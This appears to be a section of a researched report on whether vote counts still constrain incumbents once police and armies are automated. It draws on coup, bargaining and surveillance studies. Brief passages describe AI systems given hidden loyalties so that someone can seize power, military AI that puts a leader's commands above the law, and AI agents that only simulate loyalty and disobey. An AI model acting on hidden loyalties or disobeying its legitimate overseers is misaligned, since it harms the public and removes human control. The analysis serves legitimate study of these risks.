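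Coups and protests could become rarer under automated force even if people hated the government as much as ever. Plotters who know that they can't win will mostly not try, and Baker and colleagues themselves remark that nobody would join a coup that was certain to fail. The model holds the number of attempts constant by assuming that an attempt takes place whenever people would gain from a successful coup, however strong the regime is. Reversing its result therefore doesn't show that an incumbent with automated force would face as many coups as before and survive more of them.

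The data also show that broad support has mattered. Of 82 attempts that Baker and colleagues class as popular, 71 succeeded, while all 198 that they class as conspiracies failed. Some of those conspiracies may have failed only because someone discovered them early, so the contrast probably exaggerates how much numbers help. These regimes also relied on human soldiers who could change sides. Baker and colleagues present their simulations as thought experiments in which only one factor changes at a time, and a modest change in coup-proofing is much smaller than a change to an army that needs no soldiers. Their estimates are a good reason to keep the wish to remove an incumbent separate from the ability to do it, but they don't show how large *M* would have to be, or how low *s* or *λ* would fall.

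## The case that automated force empties the signal

An incumbent who loses an election and stays in office needs many people's help. Police have to arrest protest organisers, soldiers have to guard the palace, and officials have to keep the money coming in. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could do this work while obeying just one person. That would end a dependence described by Forethought, the research organisation that published the report: "Today, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power."

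Without that dependence, an incumbent could lose by 90 to 10 in an honest, public count and have no reason to leave. This forecast rests on four claims: that repression will need fewer people, that machines won't defect, that surveillance will stop protests before they start, and that strikes will become ineffective. Each claim undermines a different part of the signalling theories, so some of the theories could survive if only one or two claims came true.

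### Fewer people, and machines that obey

Rulers have long tried to rely on a small force they can trust. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, mentions the practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control, so that resentment makes them more willing to be brutal. It argues that autonomous weapons would make this possible on a large scale, with secret police who are hard to bribe.

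If repression takes few people, vote totals are a poor measure of potential fighters. In a country of 10 million voters, an incumbent with 10 percent of the vote has a million supporters, far more than it would take to operate the machines. But a small staff can still refuse an order. If 500 operators replace 50,000 police officers, published results showing the incumbent's defeat could help those 500 act together, just as they could help army officers.

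The pessimists' argument therefore also depends on the claim that machines don't defect. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways human forces limit a government. The government can't do too much harm to the people it recruits from, because its forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. AI could weaken both limits. Governments might automate their forces because they fear falling behind other countries, even if they have no plan to escape their voters' control. Forethought adds that a head of state could then push for military AI that puts the leader's commands above the law.

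In Magaloni's model, the ruling party leaves only if the armed forces are likely enough to defect. Machines that always obey would cut that probability to zero, so it would not matter how well the opposition parties worked together. Citizens could still use agreed rules to recognise a violation and all turn out to resist on the right day, but the revolt would fail.

Automated forces might also disobey the incumbent. Forethought warns that someone could give AI systems a hidden loyalty that is very difficult to detect, and it sees the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk. Someone who had done this could seize power even after the loser of a clean election had accepted the result.

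### Surveillance and strikes

Surveillance could prevent a crowd from forming. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts real pressure on the authorities. Arresting known organisers might not be enough after an election, because an announced result can bring people out without anyone organising them. Cameras that identify everyone in the street could deter these people too.

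In the example of the hundred citizens, a citizen who joined a failed revolt lost 3, and each citizen joined if the chance of success was above 60 percent. If the police could find and punish everyone who joined a failed revolt, and this raised the loss to 20, the chance of success would have to exceed 91 percent. A vote count that once gave citizens enough confidence in each other to join might then no longer do so, even if it was as accurate and public as before.

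Surveillance also gives the incumbent another way to measure unpopularity, which Przeworski described as the job of a dictator's secret police. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, another online essay, points out that this used to take large numbers of informants, police officers and analysts, who could process only so much information. AI could remove that limit. An incumbent who might once have held an election to learn how strong the opposition was could then find out without risking defeat, and citizens would not get the information that an honest election gives them.

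Even a public that can't win a fight can reduce what the incumbent gains by winning. In the earlier bargaining example, an incumbent who was certain to win but expected to lose 30 out of 100 in the fight would accept any deal worth more than 70. If machines did the strikers' work and cut the loss to 3, the incumbent would insist on more than 97, and a heavy vote against the government would hardly change its terms. Forethought thinks AI workers might make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective in this way.

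Governments would also depend less on their citizens' taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares such governments to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and can use it to keep the elite and the army loyal.

### Whether labour or force matters more

The pessimists disagree about which change is the most dangerous. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations for the rise and survival of democracy and ranks the automation of labour and rising inequality as the greatest threats, with automated armies and cheaper repression as only contributing factors. On this view, elites accepted democracy when they had little to lose from it and it gave them things they needed, such as educated workers and willing soldiers. Automation could reverse both conditions. If most people lived on public payments while a few owned the machines, the owners would have more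 to fear from voters who wanted to redistribute wealth and less to gain from educating them.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that the distribution of political power depends mainly on military technology. It says that armoured cavalry gave autocracies an advantage, guns shifted power towards the masses, and drones may now shift it back. One reader replied that longbows, pikes and gunpowder had convincingly challenged cavalry by about 1500, and asked why democracy had not followed.

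Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for modern democracy, since countries with heavily armed citizens aren't noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is weak evidence about revolt, because private guns mattered little in Chile in 1988 or Ukraine in 2004. What mattered there was whether the armed forces backed the ruler. Von Knebel's own review also cites Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany extended the vote to prevent unrest.

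The two sides partly answer different questions. The automation of labour would mainly change how much the wealthy want an incumbent to stay, while automated force would change whether the incumbent can stay. Automated force probably matters more for the value of a vote count. In Fearon's model, the incumbent receives 1,000 a year whether or not anyone works, and the threat of revolt is still enough to make the incumbent share it, so citizens who can remove a ruler don't also have to be economically useful.

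Von Knebel mentions a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades. If that happens, rulers might still have to appease their opponents, but a vote count would be a poor guide to which opponents had the weapons.

### What police and armies have automated

Surveillance is the furthest along. By 2019, at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI surveillance and 64 were using facial recognition, according to a Carnegie index cited in *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*. Language models have since made some of this work easier. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) notes that state surveillance systems already use abilities that these models now make widely available, such as sorting texts and analysing social networks. Russia's Oculus project, for example, automatically detects restricted material online and monitors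 the people who share it.

Police drones increasingly fly themselves, but people still supervise the flights. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American police, fire and emergency agencies had the waivers they needed to send automated drones to incidents, though some had not yet started, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Lawrence (2026) reports in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* that San Francisco's police rely on centralised pilots. American waivers for flying drones out of sight used to require one pilot per drone, but DroneXL (2026) describes a new approval that lets one pilot supervise four. A police force that kept 100 drones in the air would then need 25 pilots on duty instead of 100, and those 25 could still refuse.

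Police machines that use force seem much rarer. Har and Lauer (2022) report in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* that Dallas police were the first to kill someone with a robot, using one to set off explosives against a sniper in 2016. San Francisco approved police use of such robots, but reversed the approval within weeks and banned its police from using deadly force through robots. EFF finds that elsewhere in the United States, whether police arm their drones depends more on the manufacturers' ethics than on any law. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many lawmakers and residents are only now realising how little legal protection they have. For autumn 2026, one company planned tests in Georgia and Florida schools of drones that would crash into attackers and shoot irritants at them.

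The US military's Replicator programme set out to field thousands of autonomous systems, and von Knebel cites reporting on Lavender, an AI system that Israel has used in its bombing of Gaza. But von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace all military staff in the near term. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* calls autonomous forces the most speculative of the dangers it discusses, because they will still need people for supply and maintenance. It predicts instead that a government will have "fewer people whose refusal can constrain it".

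The human operators who remain may not be much of a constraint. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including Lavender, British facial recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. They found that formal human oversight can fail because users don't comply with it. An operator who approves whatever the software recommends probably won't refuse an order, even though they could.

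### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best measurements of what AI does to protest come from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined records of local unrest in the 2010s with government contracts for facial recognition. The technology's effect is hard to measure because police bought more of it after unrest, so the places that bought the most were also the most restless.

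Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather. Some weather makes local unrest more likely, especially on days when people are protesting elsewhere in the country. They asked whether such weather had less effect on unrest where police had already acquired more facial recognition.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, though this estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from about zero to about a half. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half, but cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing and not just from having a modern local government.

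Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the clearest evidence that repression can be done with fewer people, although someone still had to analyse what the software found.

Beraja and colleagues don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. They studied local protests, demands and threats, none of which followed a national election the government had lost. People might take much greater risks after a stolen election, and a system that can pick out a few hundred protesters may be less useful against a million. But the technology has improved a lot since the 2010s.

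### Why strong incumbents still rig elections

Officials in Belarus and Venezuela announced results that the available tally sheets contradicted. An incumbent with reliable security forces should have little reason to falsify a count that doesn't matter, so these cases are some evidence against the view that vote counts have already lost their value as signals.

Forethought says that even dictators rely on others. If so, a false election result may help keep those people in line. For instance, an incumbent who obscures a defeat gives each officer less reason to expect the others to mutiny. Once machines have replaced the officers, the incumbent no longer has this reason to cheat.

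Incumbents may also rig elections when the count matters very little. Suppose staying in office is worth 10,000 to an incumbent, and an honest defeat would raise the chance of a successful revolt by just 1 percentage point. Avoiding that risk is worth 100, so the incumbent will cheat if they would lose less than that by cheating. This answers the objection, but it also means that the signal isn't completely empty.

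If the pessimists are right, incumbents should put less effort into falsifying results as they replace their human forces with automated ones. Some might abolish elections. Others might hold honest elections and ignore the results, which would fit the suggestion in *Gradual Disempowerment* that democratic processes could survive formally while meaning less. If governments with heavily automated police kept falsifying counts as much as before, they would probably still need the cooperation of someone who cared about the result.

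## The case that vote totals would still matter

An incumbent who can defeat any revolt may still want to know how many people would like to revolt. The people who control the machines, foreign governments, and politicians who hope to take over may want to know this too. A vote count could therefore be of some use even if no crowd could remove the incumbent, though it might not make an incumbent who lost the election leave.

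### What an autocrat learns from an election

In late 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist ruler, addressed a crowd that his officials had assembled in Bucharest. The crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues 2024) uses his story to introduce what Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. Repression makes people hide their opinions, so a more repressive ruler knows less about the danger he faces.

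The ruler in their model hears expressions of support and has to decide whether to mobilise the security forces against a challenge that may never come. Suppose the ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular, and an unpopular ruler would still hear cheers half the time. The chance that a ruler who hears cheers is really popular is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 57 percent.

If the opposition is willing to challenge at these odds, a ruler who doesn't mobilise falls 43 percent of the time. Mobilising is worthwhile if it costs less than 43 percent of the value of office. A partly honest election can spare the ruler this choice, because the opposition may believe the ruler really won and decide not to challenge.

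Automated force could be a less expensive way for the ruler to avoid the choice. If keeping the machines on alert takes only 2 percent of the value of office, the ruler can do it all the time and never needs to know who is cheering sincerely. Gehlbach and colleagues get the same result for very repressive regimes.

In *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections*, Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen (2024) ask why more than 80 percent of authoritarian regimes hold national elections and the rest don't. They distinguish a ruler's popularity, which nobody knows until people vote, from a ruler's strength (the ability to coerce people), which only the ruler knows. To prevent a revolt, the ruler has to give citizens at least as much as they could expect to gain from one.

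For example, suppose control of the state is worth 100 and a revolt costs the citizens 20. The revolt succeeds 40 percent of the time against an unpopular ruler and 10 percent of the time against a popular one. Citizens who know the ruler is unpopular can expect to gain 40 − 20 = 20 from a revolt, so the ruler has to give them 20. Citizens who think there is a three-in-four chance that the ruler is popular can expect 17.5 − 20 = −2.5, so the ruler doesn't have to give them anything. A ruler with this reputation does better without an election. Leventoğlu and colleagues offer the example of Brunei, where people generally believe the Sultan is strong and popular, and he has never faced a vote.

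In this model, rulers whom people believe to be strong but unpopular hold elections. If they really are strong and lose, they learn the true result but announce a victory and stay in power. Only weak rulers who lose give citizens a larger share or hand over power.

Automated force would put more rulers in the strong group. If it cuts the chance of a successful revolt against an unpopular ruler from 40 to 15 percent, a revolt is never worth 20 to the citizens. The ruler could still learn from the vote count, but the result would give the ruler no reason to concede anything to citizens.

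Egorov and Sonin (2021), in *Elections in Non-Democracies*, assume instead that rulers already know how popular they are and hold fair elections to show everyone else. They find that fair elections are less likely where the regime represses the elite heavily, but more likely where protesting is harder or riskier for ordinary citizens. So if automated policing made protest more dangerous, some autocrats might become more likely to hold fair elections. An honest count would then not prove that voters had any power over them.

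### Why a surveillance state may misjudge dissent

An autocrat may need elections because other ways of measuring discontent are unreliable. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that better software won't solve this, because of what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who is a threat needs a cut-off. If the cut-off is low, the police harass many innocent people, who then have a grievance, but if it is high, they miss real opponents.

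The dilemma is severe because active dissidents are rare. Suppose a system that is right 99 percent of the time scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That seems too strong, because a second, equally accurate test that made its mistakes independently of the first would cut the 10,000 to about 100. Real tests would probably share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

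Measuring how many people are discontented is also easier than finding ten dissidents. Suppose 60 percent of the public opposes the ruler and the system judges each person correctly nine times in ten. It will then classify 58 percent as opponents, close to the true figure. But if half of the ruler's opponents adapt by learning to pass as supporters, the system will classify only 34 percent as opponents, and the ruler will wrongly believe that most people are content. A secret ballot could reveal the true figure, as long as voters trust that it is secret.

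Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that citizens' caution under repression leaves less useful information in the data that governments use to train AI. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026), reports that Chinese censorship still relies on human reviewers to judge ambiguous posts, partly because people keep inventing puns and euphemisms. Newer language models may be better at working out an unfamiliar pun from context, but they can't recover opinions that people have decided not to write down.

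Officials distort the data too. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Later that year, protests against lockdowns broke out in many Chinese cities despite the surveillance. The government soon relaxed its Covid rules more than at any time since the pandemic began, but it also detained some protesters.

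These failures show that rulers with advanced surveillance can still be surprised, but not that a surprised ruler will fall. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that street cameras didn't stop millions of Iranians from protesting in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. A ruler with enough force can survive being badly informed, although Iran's rulers still needed people to shoot the protesters.

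Surveys are another source of information. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) notes that researchers routinely run surveys on sensitive subjects in autocracies, including one that asks Iranians whether they support protesters. It also cites evidence that people hide their opinions less than scholars have assumed. A ruler could commission such a survey and keep the results private.

China's village elections suggest that a government may weaken elections once it has a better source of information. In *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China*, Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues (2021) collected almost forty years of records from more than 200 villages. They argue that the central government introduced these elections in the 1980s and 1990s because it couldn't monitor some 700,000 village governments itself, but villagers could. Elected village heads spent more on public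 services, but they also enforced the one-child policy less strictly and allowed less seizure of village land. As county governments grew richer and could supervise villages directly, they took power away from the elected heads, though less in remote villages. If AI makes supervision easier, the remote villages may lose their autonomy too.

Rulers sometimes give voters what they want without giving up office. In *Elections, information, and policy responsiveness in autocratic regimes*, Miller (2015) compared autocracies and found that ruling parties tended to increase social and education spending after losing votes, even where they were unlikely to lose power. This is probably the best evidence that a vote count can benefit people who can't remove their rulers. But these rulers still needed workers and soldiers and had some reason to worry about unrest. A ruler without those worries could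 respond to lost votes by increasing surveillance in the districts that voted against the government.

### Agreeing on whom to obey

Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that all governments rest on opinion, because the governed always have more force than those who govern them. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Automated force could make a government stronger than its subjects, but Hume might still be right about the guards, because someone has to maintain the machines, update their software and pass on orders.

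Suppose two officials each control half of the machines. On the day of the handover, the defeated incumbent and the winner both send them orders. If the officials obey different people, the machines fight each other and both officials end up with nothing. Official A would get 10 if both obeyed the incumbent and 6 if both obeyed the winner, and for official B it is the other way round. If A thinks that B will obey the winner with probability *p*, then A does so when

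6*p* > 10(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 5/8.

A count that both officials accept can raise *p* above this level, even though A prefers the incumbent and voters have no power over either official. As in Weingast's theory, the size of the victory hardly matters.

A pessimist can reply that the officials may have their own candidate. If both would get 12 by installing a colleague, and they can talk in private, they don't need the count. They could also settle the matter another way, such as by obeying the most senior general. The count is therefore most useful when the people who control the machines want different leaders and have no other way to agree on one.

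*From Ballot-Boxes to Barracks* notes that militaries often intervene shortly after elections, so armed elites seem to pay attention to elections, though they don't always act for the winner. Kim and Sudduth argue in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* that whether nominally democratic institutions deter coups depends on who the plotters are and what they want. Some plotters may only want protection from a ruler who breaks promises, while others want to rule.

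Leventoğlu and colleagues include elites in their model and assume that a coup is more likely to succeed when citizens are unhappy. Automated force makes this assumption harder to defend. If citizens can neither help nor hinder the plotters, their unhappiness matters only if the elites care about it or expect other elites to act on it.

### Strikes, taxes and foreign pressure

As in the earlier bargaining example, people who can't win a fight may still hurt an incumbent who stays in office, for instance by striking, but a strike does less damage once machines do the strikers' work. Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year and a defeated incumbent would rather leave than lose more than 25. If human workers produce 60 units and half of them strike, the incumbent loses 30 and leaves. If machines take over most of the work and humans produce only 10 units, the incumbent loses 5 when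 half the workers strike, and stays.

A tax strike also depends on human labour where governments mainly tax wages. If most income goes to the owners of machines, only they can withhold much tax. They might use the vote count to decide together whom to pay, but they may have done well under the incumbent. Consumers could boycott firms that sell to the public, though this would matter less to a government that bought most of what the machines produced.

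Foreign governments' leverage over the incumbent doesn't depend on how much the country's workers produce. They can refuse to recognise an incumbent who lost, freeze money held abroad and stop selling spare parts. If the incumbent in the example loses 10 from sanctions, that loss is the same whether humans produce 60 or 10 of the country's output. Sanctions alone aren't enough to make the incumbent leave, and in the automated economy, adding the strike raises the loss only to 15.

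*Electoral Reversals* argues that outside pressure may come too late to stop a seizure of power, but that foreign donors then have plenty of time to push the new regime towards elections. Donors would have less influence over a country that automation had made rich. But a country that relied on imported chips to run its machines might be more vulnerable to outside pressure than before, at least until it could make its own. Foreign governments also have their own interests, and some may recognise a loser who is friendly to them. Even if they all backed the winner, the enforcement would come from outside the country, as it did in Venezuela.

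### Machines that disobey or break down

The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people through punishment and loyalty, and neither works on an AI agent. No court can imprison an agent that can move or multiply quickly, and the agent can only simulate devotion to the party. Outsiders can also hack it. If AI reduces the need for workers, the regime will also face more people who are unemployed and resentful.

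Veitch gives good reasons to doubt that machines will always obey the incumbent. But a machine that disobeys the incumbent doesn't necessarily obey the winner, and it might do something nobody wants. Governments can also control software by retraining it, restricting its access or switching it off, although none of these methods is fully reliable.

Unreliable machines are most likely to help voters if they force the incumbent to keep human supervisors. A published election defeat could help those supervisors refuse orders together. The incumbent needs fewer supervisors as the machines become more reliable.

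Breakdowns could also give the public an opportunity to resist. Suppose each year there is a one-in-ten chance of a failure that leaves the incumbent without protection for a few days. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. People would have to act quickly, and remembering a heavy vote against the incumbent might give them the confidence to do it. But if the last honest election was eight years earlier, they would know less about how others felt now. An incumbent who worried about breakdowns would therefore have a reason to cancel later elections.

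### Obeying the count because it is the rule

Hume distinguished between obeying a government out of interest and obeying it because it has a right to rule. People who control automated force might obey the winner of an election for the second reason. Suppose official A from the earlier example also gains 5 from doing what the rules require. A then obeys the winner when

6*p* + 5 > 10(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 5/16.

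A now needs to be only 31 percent sure that B will do the same, down from 62.5 percent. If B knows that A feels this way, B can be more confident too, so a fairly modest sense of duty could have a large effect.

Some evidence suggests that elections can create this kind of respect. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues found that Chinese villagers who were at an impressionable age when elections began trusted local officials more. This may be because elected officials provided better services, not because villagers thought winning an election gave the officials a right to govern. Either way, the villagers' trust didn't stop county governments from taking power from elected village heads.

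Other evidence is also mixed. Concessions tend to follow earlier concessions, perhaps out of habit, though Little doubts that explanation. Graham and Svolik's American respondents mostly stuck with their own side's undemocratic candidates, and the people who control the machines would face a much greater temptation than those voters did. But there might be only a few of these people, so one or two who took the rules seriously could be enough to stop the incumbent.

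One proposal would make the effect of a vote depend less on anyone's sense of duty. Engineers could build automated forces to obey whichever candidate the election authority certifies as the winner. A defeated incumbent would then lose command upon certification, and the count would work as an instruction to the machines instead of a threat of revolt. But the incumbent would have strong reasons to corrupt the election authority or change the software beforehand.

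### Informing, coordinating and constraining

A count informs people if they learn something from it. It coordinates them if it helps them act together, and it constrains the incumbent if it gives the incumbent a reason to leave or to govern differently. The reasons for expecting votes to keep their value preserve these effects to different degrees:

| Reason | Informing | Coordinating | Constraining |
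|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers want to measure discontent | Yes | Not necessarily | Only if discontent can hurt the ruler |
| A few people control the machines | Shows them who won | Yes, if they have no better way to choose | Yes, if they choose the winner |
| Workers and taxpayers can withhold support | Yes | Yes | While the government needs their work or money |
| Foreign governments can apply pressure | Yes | Yes, among those governments | While the country needs trade, aid or parts |
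| Machines are unreliable | Yes | Yes, among supervisors or the public | While supervisors or breakdowns put the incumbent at risk |
| People respect the result | Shows them who won | Makes it easier | If the incumbent or the controllers respect it |

A better-informed ruler can be harder for citizens to constrain. *Are non-competitive elections good for citizens?* treats elections that the regime is sure to win as a public signal of its strength, and observes that this information helps the regime manage politics more effectively. A ruler could use district results to decide which local leaders to buy off and which to arrest. *Autocratic elections* suggests that electoral institutions may help autocrats survive in the longer run by strengthening their ability to repress and co-opt people, even though each election is dangerous for them.
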